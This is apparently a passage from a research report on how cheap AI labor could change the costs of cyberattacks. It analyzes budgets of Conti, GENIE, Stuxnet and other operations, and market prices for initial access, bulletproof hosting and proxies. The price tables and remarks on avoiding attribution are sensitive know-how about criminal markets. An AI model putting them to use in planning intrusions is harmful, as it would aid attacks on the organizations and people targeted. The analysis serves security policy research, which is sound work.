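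Nobody has measured this elasticity for hacking, and a single value could not describe every input. APT28's attack through its target's neighbors and GCHQ's hack of Belgacom both suggest that skilled work and access can substitute for each other. A source who knows something that nobody has written down is much harder to replace. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs that AI does not make cheaper take a growing share of the budget. With s = 0.4 and fixed proportions, their share rises from 60 to 91 percent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a similar effect in Jones and Tonetti's model of economic growth, where work that improves slowly holds back the growth of the whole economy if the elasticity between tasks is below 1.

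Cheap labor can also make other inputs more valuable. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI to matter especially when many targets become available at once, for example after someone posts a large batch of stolen logins. Human attackers have time to try only some of them, but AI systems could try them all, so each login would be worth more to a buyer. If demand pushed up the price of the other inputs, attackers would lose part of their savings. In the s = 0.4 case with fixed proportions, a 57 percent price rise would cancel the savings. With s = 0.8, the price would have to more than quadruple.

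### Keeping the budget and attacking more

An attacker who can run the same operation for less money may run more operations. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law in 1988, when he observed that people who get faster computers tend to give them bigger problems. Attackers' total spending could then stay the same while the number of attacks rises.

Murphy and Stone start from a simple model in which a criminal attacks when the expected return exceeds the cost. Under this model, nobody attempts an attack that costs $100,000 and would bring in $50,000 on average. If AI lowers the cost to $31,600, as it would with a labor share (s) of 0.8, the attack becomes profitable. If s = 0.4, the cost falls only to $65,800 and the attack remains unprofitable for now. A moderate difference in labor share can decide whether a whole class of targets becomes worth attacking.

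Murphy and Stone argue that skilled labor and exploit development limit the number of attacks today, and that vulnerable targets are plentiful. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The ransomware group Conti advertised jobs with demanding skill requirements, which suggests that it would have carried out more attacks with more staff. This evidence is indirect, and fear of arrest also deters attackers. They expect AI to weaken that deterrent as well, because investigators often identify attackers by human traces such as working hours and reused code. A lower chance of arrest would reduce the risk premium, a saving not included in the formula.

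States could respond in the same way. One hundred OC4 operations at the full $10 million each cost $1 billion. The same budget would pay for about 316 operations if s = 0.8 and about 152 if s = 0.4. Both figures assume that the state can find enough additional footholds and sources at the old price.

A state could also spend the savings on repeated attempts against one important target. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, three attempts raise the chance to 49 percent, and with s = 0.8 they cost slightly less than one did before. The 49 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the first fails because the attacker has nobody inside the building, the next two will probably fail for the same reason, and by then the defender may be looking for them.

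## What complete budgets show

The savings formula requires an itemized budget, which attackers rarely disclose. The known budgets come from leaks, police investigations, or researchers who list what an operation must have used and look up the prices. Labor's share of these budgets ranges from zero to 99 percent. Much of this range comes from differences in what the budgets include, since some omit whole groups of workers and others omit nearly all non-labor costs.

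### A ransomware group's payroll

Trend Micro's *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business* (Sancho and Fuentes, 2023) estimates that wages make up 80 percent of a typical large criminal organization's operating expenses and 78 percent of a small one's. Each figure comes from a hypothetical income statement modeled on one real group, so neither is an average across many groups. Sancho and Fuentes drew on arrests, closed cases, inside sources and leaked chats, filled the gaps with estimates, and warned that the statements are not real accounts.

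That group is Conti, a ransomware gang that appeared in 2020 and folded in 2022. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In February 2022, after Conti declared support for Russia in the war with Ukraine, a pro-Ukrainian researcher published its internal messages. Sancho and Fuentes took the pay and rent figures below from those messages, and the database prices from the sellers.

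| Monthly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay of 52 people | $97,447 |
| Pay of 16 people | $23,347 |
| Pay of six people | $12,500 |
| Pay of four people | $9,000 |
| Pay of three people | $3,000 |
| Rent for two offices | $26,000 |
| Subscriptions to two databases of companies | About $1,700 |

The five groups of staff cost $145,294 a month, or about $1,800 a person. Sancho and Fuentes also give a total payroll of about $165,000. If that total replaces the five lines, wages make up 86 percent of the costs in the table. The share falls to 80 percent only if Conti spent roughly $13,600 a month more than the table shows on servers, software and everything else.

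Even then, the largest expense after wages was office rent, which Conti paid only because it had staff and would not need to pay if AI took over their work. Wages and rent together make up 93 percent of the budget. Conti also had a human resources manager and six specialists, whom a group with few human employees would hardly need. AI could therefore remove more of the budget than the wage line alone.

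The payroll figure is probably too low. Conti had about 350 employees, but Sancho and Fuentes count only about 60 people whom the group paid from its bitcoin fund. CPO Magazine's *Criminal Operating Expenses Mostly Go to Wages* divides the $165,000 among all 350, which would mean $471 a month each. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly $2,000 a month that Conti's developers earned. If all 350 earned $2,000, the payroll would be $700,000 a month, and with the same other costs, labor's share would rise to 94 percent.

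The $165,000 also excludes outside collaborators. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that Conti took in about $180 million in 2021, a figure Sancho and Fuentes use. If labor made up 80 percent of Conti's operating expenses, those expenses came to about $2.5 million a year, or 1.4 percent of that revenue. Most of the rest presumably went to the leaders and to collaborators who worked for a cut of the ransoms. Only part of such a cut pays for labor, and nobody outside the group knows how large that part was.

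Eliminating Conti's entire wage bill of $165,000 a month would have saved about $2 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what victims paid, and barely changed its profits. AI labor would have been worth far more to Conti for attacking more victims than for saving wages. This fits Murphy and Stone's reading of the group's job advertisements as a sign that it lacked people, not money. Conti recruited through ordinary job websites and offered retention bonuses to employees who threatened to leave when they found out what the business was.

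### Groups that sell to other attackers

Sancho and Fuentes modeled the 78 percent labor share for small groups on Scan4You, a service that criminals used between 2012 and 2017 to check whether antivirus software would catch their malware. Two men ran it, with at least five resellers. Scan4You did not need to break into anyone's network to earn money, so the figure is evidence about the labor that goes into a service attackers buy, not the labor that goes into an intrusion.

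Sancho and Fuentes assumed an average Russian IT salary of $1,500 to $2,000 a month and 40 virtual machines at what appears to be $12 each. With two workers, wages would be 86 to 89 percent of these expenses, so the published 78 percent probably reflects other costs as well. The wages are notional in any case, because the partners kept the profits. One of them, Ruslans Bondars, had a day job as a software developer and looked after the servers in the evening.

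For a buyer, labor's share of the seller's revenue matters more than its share of the seller's expenses. Scan4You took in about $15,000 a month. Two salaries of $1,500 to $2,000 each are only 20 to 27 percent of that, so most of what customers paid was profit. If AI had run the service for nothing and the partners had passed on the whole saving, prices would have fallen by about a quarter. That is within the 10 to 40 percent that DeSombre Bernsen's figures imply for exploits, although the two products have little in common.

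The study's midsize example, MaxiDed, had a much lower labor share. MaxiDed sold bulletproof hosting, which is server space from a provider that tolerates criminal use. It took in $3.4 million between 2011 and May 2018 and made $679,741 before paying for wages, office space and equipment. That profit matches the 20 percent fee MaxiDed charged the merchants who supplied its servers, so the other $2.7 million presumably went to the merchants. Sancho and Fuentes put wages at $1,000 per employee per month. At that rate, six employees would have cost about $504,000 over seven years, or 16 percent of wages and merchant payments combined. With ten employees, the share would have been 24 percent.

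MaxiDed's labor share is low because it resold other people's servers. Part of the $2.7 million it paid merchants covered their work finding, setting up and replacing machines, but that work appears in MaxiDed's books as a purchase. An attacker who rented a server from MaxiDed would record the whole price as infrastructure, even though some of it paid for labor by the merchants and MaxiDed.

### Tools without people, and people without tools

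Some estimates leave out labor. The security company Positive Technologies studied the tools used by 29 active advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled attackers who run long campaigns, and what such tools cost on criminal markets and elsewhere. According to Dark Reading's *APT Groups Make Quadruple What They Spend on Attack Tools*, a full set of tools for attacking a large financial company has a starting cost of up to $55,000, while some espionage campaigns start at over $500,000.

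These figures are useful for the purchased part of a budget, but an analyst has to add wages to calculate labor's share. If tools cost $500,000, wages would have to be $2 million for labor to reach 80 percent of the budget, enough to pay ten people $200,000 each for a year. Labor's share would be lower for a smaller or worse-paid team.

The totals are least reliable for the most skilled groups. Espionage groups rarely buy on criminal markets the tools they use to break in. They tend to use custom tools, whose prices Positive Technologies found impossible to estimate. Counting only purchases therefore understates the cost of running a group that writes its own tools.

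One of the company's examples includes the cost of cashing out, which rarely appears in accounts of hacking. The criminal group Silence stole the equivalent of $930,000 from Russia's PIR Bank, probably after spending about $66,000 on tools. It then paid between 15 and 50 percent of the stolen money to money mules and other services that withdrew the cash from the bank's ATMs. That comes to between $139,500 and $465,000, or two to seven times the cost of the tools.

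Suppose Silence had five people working for six months at $2,000 a month, as much as a Conti developer earned. Their pay would total $60,000, or 48 percent of a budget that covers tools and wages but not mules. Including the mules lowers the share to between 10 and 23 percent. Withdrawing cash takes little skill, so most of the mules' pay probably compensates them for appearing on camera and risking arrest, which an AI system cannot do for them. A thief who could move the money without cash would avoid paying mules, but that saving would come from changing how the thief collects the money, not from cheaper programmers.

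Malone (2012) found nearly the opposite in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. He priced a generic cyberattack using low and high prices for computers, rented or self-built botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and services that hide an attacker's address. He used an American salary guide to price labor. The low estimate includes one security specialist for a quarter of a year, and the high estimate includes five for a full year.

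| | Cheap attack | Expensive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $26,687 | $508,713 |
| Hardware and software | $383 | $10,295 |
| Total | $27,070 | $519,008 |
| Labor share | 99% | 98% |

Labor accounts for nearly all the cost in Malone's budgets because he assumed that most attack software is free or homemade and excluded zero-days as rare. He cites a published price range of $5,000 to $250,000 for zero-days, and one at the upper price would reduce labor's share of the expensive attack's cost to 66 percent. Malone also doubts that cybercriminals earn American IT salaries.

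Malone's thesis includes a budget with no labor. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of its capital, attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and news websites with traffic for several weeks. Malone took 86 attacks that a security company had measured over about a week, sorted them by volume and assigned each a botnet rental price of $125, $250 or $500. The prices added up to $18,000, which he multiplied by four to get $72,000 for the month.

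The budget's recorded labor share is zero, although people did plenty of work. Some attackers broke into websites and defaced them, which Malone says would add at least the hours they spent. Many attackers were apparently Russian patriots who volunteered their time. The botnet rental also paid for someone's work hijacking the machines. AI could therefore have made the attacks on Estonia cheaper, even though the budget lists no wages.

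### An American hacking program

The most detailed government budget is for GENIE, a program the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into foreign computers and networks. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the budget in 2013. The program's budget pages, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *GENIE*, list a request for $651.7 million for fiscal year 2013, along with 1,231 civilian and 639 military positions. Adding up the lines for its five sub-projects gives the following division.

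| Category | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contract services | $411.2 million | 63.1% |
| Civilian pay and benefits | $173.1 million | 26.6% |
| Equipment | $43.3 million | 6.6% |
| Supplies, rent and travel | $24.1 million | 3.7% |

GENIE's apparent labor share of 27 percent, a third of Conti's, is too low for two reasons. First, the budget includes no pay for the 639 military positions, which it lists under the armed services' personnel accounts without any amounts. Second, the $411.2 million for contract services must include a good deal of labor, since the budget mentions contractor support for an operations center and for testing. The budget doesn't divide that sum into contractors' pay, their profits and the things they supplied.

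The next table shows how much these gaps matter, assuming a military position costs as much as the average civilian one, about $140,600 a year. At that rate, military positions would add $89.8 million to the program's cost.

| Labor's part of contract services | Labor share, budget as written | Labor share with military pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 35% |
| Half | 58% | 63% |
| 80 percent | 77% | 80% |
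| All | 90% | 91% |

The contractors' part of the work is the main uncertainty, since military pay changes the result by 8 points at most. A share of 60 to 80 percent seems the most reasonable guess, because writing and testing software is mostly labor, but contractors also charge for overhead, profit and purchased goods.

Purchased software flaws were a small item by comparison. The NSA devoted $25.1 million, or 3.9 percent of GENIE's budget, to "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" from private sellers, according to the Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a newspaper report on the Snowden documents. In the budget pages, this sum is an increase over the previous year, and part of it was for helping tools stay on target systems, so it is not the NSA's total spending on purchased flaws. The cost of finding flaws would appear under pay for the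 agency's own staff and under contract services for contractors.

Physical access is even harder to see in the accounts. When the NSA could not reach a target remotely, it placed hardware or altered software in or near the target, usually with help from other intelligence or military organizations. GENIE's budget for 2013 added one civilian and 61 military positions for developing and managing such access. The soldiers' pay was in other accounts, and most of the cost of the CIA officers and military units that helped presumably was too. GENIE's budget therefore shows almost no spending on close access.

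GENIE's budget covered the whole operation, so dividing it by the program's goals gives only average costs. In 2013, the NSA aimed to have implants, meaning hidden malware or hardware, at 85,000 to 96,000 points around the world, with 9,000 to 10,000 in active use. That works out to $65,000 to $72,000 per active implant. The NSA also planned for 750 to 800 of these implants to contribute to intelligence reports, at an average of $815,000 to $869,000 each. Adding one more implant would have cost less than the average, because the tools and listening posts already existed.

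The same targets suggest that the NSA was short of labor. In 2011 it had active implants on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448, or 12 percent, even with a staff of 1,870. According to the Daily Herald, the need for human operators to control the machines had limited the program's growth. For GENIE's next phase, the agency had brought online an automated system called TURBINE, which could manage "potentially millions of implants". The 2013 budget also set aside $49 million, or 7.5 percent, for a system called VALIANTEAGLE to plan, manage and carry out operations more efficiently.

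An agency in that position would probably use cheaper labor to exploit the access it already has, and its budget might not shrink. Its existing implants would also become more valuable, much as Murphy and Stone expect stolen logins to. The figures are from 2011, and using every machine fully may never have been the aim, since many compromised computers hold nothing of interest.

Another program in the same leaked budget had far fewer employees relative to its budget. *SIGINT Enabling* (2013) describes a project that worked with American and foreign technology companies, covertly or openly, to make their commercial products exploitable for signals intelligence. The project requested $254.9 million for 2013 and had 141 civilian positions and no military ones. If its employees cost as much per person as GENIE's, their pay was about $19.8 million, or 8 percent of the budget. Its budget per position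 was about $1.8 million, compared with roughly $350,000 at GENIE.

Some of the other 92 percent may have paid for engineering at the companies, and AI could make that engineering cheaper. But the project also depended on the companies' position as makers of widely used products, which programming cannot replace. A hacking unit that later exploits one of those products benefits from the project, but the unit's own budget doesn't include the expense.

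### What Stuxnet cost

In his other case study, Malone estimated that the Stuxnet sabotage program cost the United States and Israel about $4.7 million, broken down as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten people for four years at $87,644 a year | $3,505,760 |
| Computers and other infrastructure | $242,032 |
| One centrifuge for testing | $20,000 |
| Surcharge of 25 percent for secrecy | $941,947 |
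| Total | $4,709,739 |

Wages are 74 percent of the total, or 93 percent before the surcharge. The surcharge comes from a memoir about secret projects at the aircraft maker Lockheed. It is a fifth of the total, so the labor share stays below 80 percent however high wages are. Some of the surcharge would also pay for labor, but by guards and security staff, whose work a programmer's replacement could not take over.

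Malone's figure of ten people working for four years is also a guess. Symantec, a security company that analyzed the code, estimated that a core team of five to ten people wrote it in six months. That is 2.5 to 5 person-years, compared with Malone's 40, and would cost $219,000 to $438,000 at his rate of pay. Symantec's estimate excluded management, quality assurance and the people who built test systems, and Malone's longer period could include some of that work.

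The test equipment is a more serious omission. Malone allowed for a single centrifuge, while Smeets describes a rebuilt installation with centrifuges that had belonged to Libya. At Malone's price of $20,000 each, a hundred centrifuges would have cost $2 million and reduced the labor share to 49 percent. The United States and Israel already had the Libyan machines, so an estimate of the operation's added cost to them could reasonably omit the purchase price, but a newcomer would have to find a supplier.

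The largest gap in Malone's budget is espionage, which has no line of its own. Slayton (2017) also analyzed Stuxnet's costs and benefits in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* In a policy brief on the same research, International Security's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she identifies intelligence as the operation's great expense. The attackers had to know the methods and settings that controlled the pressure in Iran's centrifuges. Engineers pass much of this knowledge to one another without writing it down, so getting it required spies on the ground, at considerable expense and risk.

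If espionage had cost as much as everything in Malone's budget, the ten-person team's wages would be 37 percent of the total, or 12 percent if it had cost five times as much. Public data don't show which is closer. The omission of espionage from Malone's budget also helps explain why Malone and Slayton disagree about who spent more. Malone concluded that Iran's defenses cost about seven times as much as the attack, counting an estimate of Iran's whole nuclear security budget as defense costs. Slayton finds that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders.

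Slayton nevertheless concludes that skilled labor dominated the costs on both sides. This is consistent with her emphasis on intelligence because she counts many kinds of workers as skilled labor, including nuclear engineers who understood enrichment and how to disrupt it. AI systems might do some of the engineers' analysis, such as working out which pressure change would damage a centrifuge, but they could not have taken the Dutch mole's place inside the Iranian plant. A budget can therefore go almost entirely to paying people even when AI could do only part of their work.

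### Why the labor shares differ

Omissions can push the labor share in either direction. Leaving out people whom the attacker doesn't pay, such as GENIE's soldiers and the volunteers in the Estonian attacks, makes the share too low. Leaving out assets that the attacker already owned makes it higher. Conti had acquired the source code of two other criminal projects, TrickBot and Emotet, before the period covered by the payroll that Sancho and Fuentes reconstructed, and the price does not appear among the monthly costs. MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing business on its servers, which earned them far more than hosting did. Because they owned MaxiDed, they could cheaply use infrastructure that a competitor would have had to rent at full price. A newcomer's budget has to include such assets, but a budget for one more attack can leave out their purchase price.

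Pay levels also affect labor's share of the budget, because brokers and server companies don't charge a criminal less when his programmers earn Russian salaries. Malone's five specialists would cost $120,000 a year at Conti's rates instead of $508,713. The labor share of his expensive attack would fall only from 98 to 92 percent, because the other costs are small. With a $250,000 zero-day in the budget, the share would fall from 66 to 32 percent.

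Low pay also reduces the possible savings by raising *r*, the cost of AI relative to the people it replaces. An AI system that does a year's work for $10,000 costs 5 percent of a $200,000 American salary but 42 percent of the $24,000 that a Conti developer earned. If AI takes over 90 percent of the work and the labor share is 80 percent, costs fall by a factor of 3.2 for the American operation but only 1.7 for the Russian one. Two groups with the same labor share can therefore have different reasons to adopt AI. The Russian group would gain more from the speed of AI and from not having to recruit, which may matter more to it than wages.

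None of the budgets records everything an attacker spent on a single intrusion. Conti and GENIE are the closest to real spending records, and after corrections both are compatible with a labor share of around 80 percent. Their agreement is weak evidence, because GENIE reaches that level only if labor makes up most of its contract services. Labor shares are low mainly for businesses that resell other people's work, for access programs, and in budgets that left out wages.

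| Budget | Amount covered | Labor share as recorded or estimated | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti, from chats and estimates by Sancho and Fuentes | About $206,000 a month | 80% | 93% with office rent; 94% if all 350 employees earned $2,000 a month |
| Scan4You, same study | Expenses of a two-person service | 78% | 20–27% of what customers paid |
| MaxiDed, same study | About $3.2 million over seven years, with six employees | 16% | 24% with ten employees; higher with the merchants' own labor |
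| Silence's bank theft, from Dark Reading | $66,000 of tools | 0% | 10–23% with assumed wages and money mules |
| Generic attack, Malone | $27,000 to $519,000 | 98–99% | 66% for the expensive version with a $250,000 zero-day |
| Attacks on Estonia, Malone | $72,000 of botnet rental | 0% | Higher with volunteers' time and the botnet owners' work |
| Stuxnet, Malone | $4.7 million | 74% | 49% with 100 test centrifuges; 37% if espionage doubled the cost |
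| GENIE, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | $651.7 million a year | 27% | 63–80% with military pay and half to four-fifths of contract services |
| *SIGINT Enabling* | $254.9 million a year | 8%, at GENIE's average pay | Higher with any engineering done at the companies |

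## Purchased access and command-and-control infrastructure

None of these budgets lists purchased access to the target, and few itemize servers. But criminals trade both openly, so prices are better known than for most things attackers buy. For ordinary victims, both are cheap enough to take up little of a well-funded operation's budget.

### Four routes to a foothold

An attacker can buy working access from a broker, log in with stolen credentials, break in without help, or use access that its government already holds. *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), a report by the security company ZeroFox, says brokers do much of the scouting and intrusion work that usually takes weeks, so the buyer is paying partly for labor already done. Rapid7, another security company, surveyed brokers' offers from late 2024 and found that 71.4 percent included some level of privilege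 on the victim's network as well as an entry point.

Stolen credentials don't guarantee access. Someone still has to test them, and a second login step can make them useless, as APT28 found in Washington. Many come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. Recorded Future's *Dissecting the Costs of Cybercriminal Operations*, an older account of criminal prices, puts unsorted data from infected machines at $20 a gigabyte, but credentials for a particular resource at $100 to $200 a set. It suggests that some buyers who pay for a search for particular credentials are corporate or government spies. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), 43.9 percent of the incidents its responders handled in 2025 involved a valid account without a second login step. Some of those intruders may have bought the login from a broker, but a bought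 login looks the same as one obtained any other way.

An attacker who doesn't buy access must do the work of breaking in. At the $2,000 a month that a Conti developer earned, two to four weeks of this work would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000. Brokers can charge less because they use one method against many networks.

An operation that uses a state's existing access, such as a tap on a domestic telephone company, pays only for upkeep but risks losing that access. Brokers' price lists are no guide to its value, because nobody could buy an equivalent.

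### What brokers charge

Security companies collect the asking prices that brokers advertise on criminal forums. The table draws on Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025), Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), and figures that the crime-prevention company Darkweb IQ supplied for Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026).

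| Survey | Period | Mean price | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberint, four forums | 2023 | $1,979 | Median $1,000; 41% under $1,000 |
| Cyberint, four forums | 2024 | $2,047 | 58% under $1,000 |
| Rapid7, three forums | Late 2024 | $2,726 | Nearly 40% between $500 and $1,000 |
| Rapid7, five forums | Late 2025 | $113,275 | Mean of almost $6,400 on the forum RAMP |
| Darkweb IQ | Early 2026 | $439 | $1,427 in early 2023 |

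The median is a better guide than the mean because a few expensive offers pull the mean up. Cyberint's mean rose slightly in 2024 even though the median must have fallen below $1,000.

Rapid7's mean asking price of $113,275 is an outlier. The company attributes it largely to DarkForums, a marketplace it had not surveyed the year before. Rapid7 counted 530 sale threads in six months, which at that average would total about $60 million. Chainalysis traced only $14 million in cryptocurrency payments to brokers in all of 2025. Even if Chainalysis missed much of the trade, buyers are unlikely to have paid most of what sellers asked. Rapid7 also describes the access on DarkForums as low- to mid-tier, so six-figure prices there seem to reflect what sellers hoped to get more than the market rate.

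The price of access depends on the privileges it provides. ZeroFox puts a remote login with few privileges at $100 to $2,000 and an ordinary employee's account on the company network at $500 to $5,000. Control of one machine costs $1,000 to $10,000. A domain administrator's account, which controls every computer on the organization's Windows network, costs about $8,167 on average. Access to large enterprises and critical sectors costs $50,000 to more than $100,000, often after an auction or private negotiation.

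An administrator's account sells for more than an employee's partly because it saves the buyer the work of gaining higher privileges. A buyer with cheap AI labor could buy the employee's account and have the AI do that work, so the premium for administrator privileges should shrink as attackers adopt AI.

Price is less closely tied to the victim's size. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that brokers quote the victim's revenue to justify their prices, and ZeroFox considers revenue the main influence on price. But on the forum Exploit, Rapid7 found that average victim revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million in a year while the average price rose sixfold. Cyberint profiles a broker called Miyako, whose average price was $562.50 even though the victims reportedly included a $7 billion French energy distributor and a subdivision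 of the FBI. A famous victim therefore doesn't guarantee a high price, perhaps because an entry point into a large organization may not give access to anything important.

### Payments to brokers and ransom payments

Chainalysis estimates that access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, equal to about 1.7 percent of the roughly $820 million that ransomware groups received.

The ratio compares the revenues of access brokers and ransomware groups. It doesn't show what share of their income ransomware groups spend on access, because some groups break in without a broker, some brokers' customers are not ransomware groups, and brokers buy from one another. Both totals are likely to grow as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Brokers' sales seem to contribute to ransomware attacks, since ransom payments rose above their usual level in the 30 days after unusually large payments to brokers.

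Some access providers take a cut of the ransom instead of a fee. Intel 471's *How initial access offers power intrusions and ransomware* reports that an actor called tramp, who planned to use Conti's ransomware, considered both arrangements in 2021. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP*, an analysis of a leaked forum database, also found buyers offering a percentage of their profits. A 10 percent cut of the 2025 median ransom payment of $59,556 would be about $6,000. If 28 percent of victims pay, as Chainalysis estimates for 2025, the provider would average nearly $1,700 per victim, almost four times the $439 list price. If many providers work this way, payments to brokers understate the cost of access.

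The ratio also doesn't give access's share of an attacker's expenses, which could be much higher in a very profitable business. Conti's operating expenses came to about 1.4 percent of its revenue. If that were typical, ransomware groups with $820 million in revenue would have had about $11.5 million in operating expenses. Another $14 million for access, or 1.7 percent of revenue, would make up 55 percent of the combined total. One gang's accounts from 2021 can't establish the real figure, and they leave out the collaborators who often buy the access.

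### Why hardened targets rarely appear

A broker usually looks for any network that is easy to enter and valuable enough to sell. If each attempt costs $40 of work and one in ten succeeds, a foothold costs the broker $400. If only one in 10,000 succeeds against well-defended organizations, a foothold costs $400,000, with no guarantee of a buyer. Brokers therefore concentrate on easily entered networks, and list prices cover only the networks they managed to enter.

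The machines on offer fit this explanation. Cyberint found that, among 2024 listings that named a security product, 53 percent named only Windows Defender, the protection built into Windows. Brokers may have missed other defenses, and almost 40 percent of listings named no product.

Of the 333 access threads in the RAMP database, Comparitech could link only two to defense or aerospace companies, although most threads did not identify the victim's sector. Government was the largest identified sector, with 21 listings, and Rapid7 also found it was the most common sector in late 2025. The most frequent type of government access in Rapid7's survey was to an administration panel, which may control only a public website, so these findings don't show that closely guarded government networks are for sale.

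Advertising access to a careful target also risks losing it. ZeroFox notes that sellers often include the victim's name, email domain or network addresses. The advertisement can appear days or weeks before an attack, so an organization that watches the forums can find the foothold and close it. A broker with access to a valuable, alert target therefore has good reason to approach a trusted buyer privately.

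Buyers with a particular target sometimes post requests instead. Comparitech found 24 threads from people seeking access, including one for Indian government networks and another for industrial control systems in Iran. It suspects that some of these requests came from spies or people working for a state. The published requests don't show what such access would cost or whether anyone supplied it.

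An attacker targeting one hardened organization would probably have to create initial access rather than buy it, and would spend the money on skilled labor, exploits or an insider's help. An estimate for such an attack should therefore not include $439, or even $100,000, as the cost of initial access.

### How AI has affected the access market

The average price of access in Darkweb IQ's data fell by 69 percent in three years. The company attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access created by competition, automation, AI-assisted tools and large amounts of infostealer data. It says that control of a large company's whole network still sells at a premium.

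Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) goes further and attributes the whole decline to criminals' AI agents, which it says were automating initial access in the first half of 2026. The timing makes this unlikely. SANS, a security training organization, reports an average price of about $671 for 2025. If that figure comes from the same data, more than three-quarters of the fall happened before 2026. Cyberint's surveys also show that cheap listings became more common between 2023 and 2024, when AI agents could do far less.

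ZeroFox's figures match Darkweb IQ's so closely that they probably aren't independent evidence. Both start at $1,427, though ZeroFox describes this as the price of lower-tier access, not of access in general. If ZeroFox is right, the figures are little help in judging how the price of better access has changed.

The number of offers doesn't clearly point to AI either. ZeroFox counted about 370 public listings in the first quarter of 2026, down from 620 a year earlier, and thinks sellers moved to private channels after police closed major forums. Darkweb IQ's count of private offers only partly supports this explanation, since it rose from 646 in January 2025 to 1,127 in June but fell to 675 by January 2026. If AI agents have greatly increased the supply of footholds, attackers may be using the footholds themselves instead of selling them.

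ZeroFox reports that brokers are experimenting with AI to choose targets, write deceptive messages and organize stolen access. In the nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, initial access is among the three attack stages where AI helps most. The paper's results are based on estimates by experts and language models, not on observed attacks.

A further fall in the price of access would save most attackers little. The drop from $1,427 to $439 saved a buyer $988 per foothold, less than 0.1 percent of an OC3 operation's $1 million ceiling. The saving matters more to a group that targets many victims. Ransomware groups claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025, while total ransom payments fell by about 8 percent. Cheap access may have contributed to the extra attacks, but it did not make them more lucrative.

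### What servers and relays cost

An attacker can cheaply rent a server from an ordinary hosting company, but the company may shut it down when someone complains. Bulletproof hosts ignore complaints. Residential proxy services rent out household internet connections as relays. Networks of hijacked routers and other devices also relay traffic, some through several devices in a row.

Deloitte's *Black-market ecosystem* (2018) gives a historical price list, based on advertisements from January 2017 onward.

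| Service | Monthly price |
|---|---|
| Bulletproof virtual server | $8 to $130 |
| Bulletproof dedicated server | $200 to $800 |
| Fast-flux hosting, which automatically replaces blocked servers | $70 to $500 |
| 1,000 proxies on hijacked machines | $38 to $750 |
| Virtual private network, which hides the user's address | Under $10 to about $60 |

The proxy range is uncertain because Deloitte's averages for individual vendors run only from $27 to $375. Deloitte estimated that some whole criminal businesses could operate for as little as $34 a month, while others needed about $3,800 or more.

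Buying one of each service at the top price would have cost $2,240 a month, or $13,440 for six months. That is 1.3 percent of an OC3 operation's maximum budget, so getting the infrastructure for free would hardly have reduced its total cost. The savings would have mattered more to a lone attacker with a few thousand dollars.

### The Russian officers' bitcoin

The best-known spending figure for a state's hacking infrastructure comes from a July 2018 US indictment of 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of Democratic Party organizations and others during the 2016 election. Prosecutors alleged that the officers laundered the equivalent of more than $95,000, mostly using bitcoin to buy servers, register domain names and pay other hacking expenses. Individual payments could be tiny, and one instruction quoted in the indictment was to send 0.026043 bitcoin, worth about $10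 at the time.

The indictment gives no salaries. If the 12 officers had each worked on the operation for one year at $24,000, what a Conti developer earned, their pay would have been $288,000, and infrastructure would have been 25 percent of the combined cost. At $100,000 each, it would have been 7 percent. Both shares are probably too high because the officers surely had support staff, although the government may also have paid for equipment that prosecutors did not trace, which would raise them.

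The exposure from these purchases may have hurt Russia more than the expense. According to the indictment, the officers used the same pool of bitcoin to lease a server in Malaysia and to buy a virtual private network (VPN) account. The server hosted DCLeaks, a website that published stolen documents. The officers used the VPN account to log in to the Twitter account of Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. The shared funds helped investigators connect DCLeaks to Guccifer 2.0. AI could keep accounts separate more carefully than a busy officer, which might reduce this kind of exposure even if the servers cost as much.

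### The labor of keeping infrastructure running

Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who provide criminal infrastructure and studied their posts on forums and chat channels. They found that much of the work is tedious administration and maintenance, much like a legitimate system administrator's. Operators have to keep servers running, manage hijacked machines and deal with customers. The boredom leads to burnout, and some operators shut their services down.

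Much of this is replaceable labor, and it is well suited to AI because the tasks are frequent and repetitive and their results are easy to check. Some services already need little human attention. Scan4You, for example, was maintained part-time.

Ordinary software has already taken over part of this work. Recorded Future says operators had to disguise their malware from antivirus programs every day, at $20 to $50 each time, or $600 to $1,500 a month. The bulletproof server that controlled the malware cost only $150 to $200. By 2018, however, Deloitte found subscriptions for disguising malware from $12 a month, generally with unlimited use. The two services may have differed in quality, but such prices leave little for AI to save. Fast-flux hosting likewise replaces blocked servers automatically, though Deloitte notes that customers pay extra for the expertise and resources behind it.

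AI may therefore improve the reliability of these services more than it lowers their price. Operators who automate the tedious work have less reason to quit, and police can't wear them down as easily by giving them more repairs to make.

### What maintenance cannot supply

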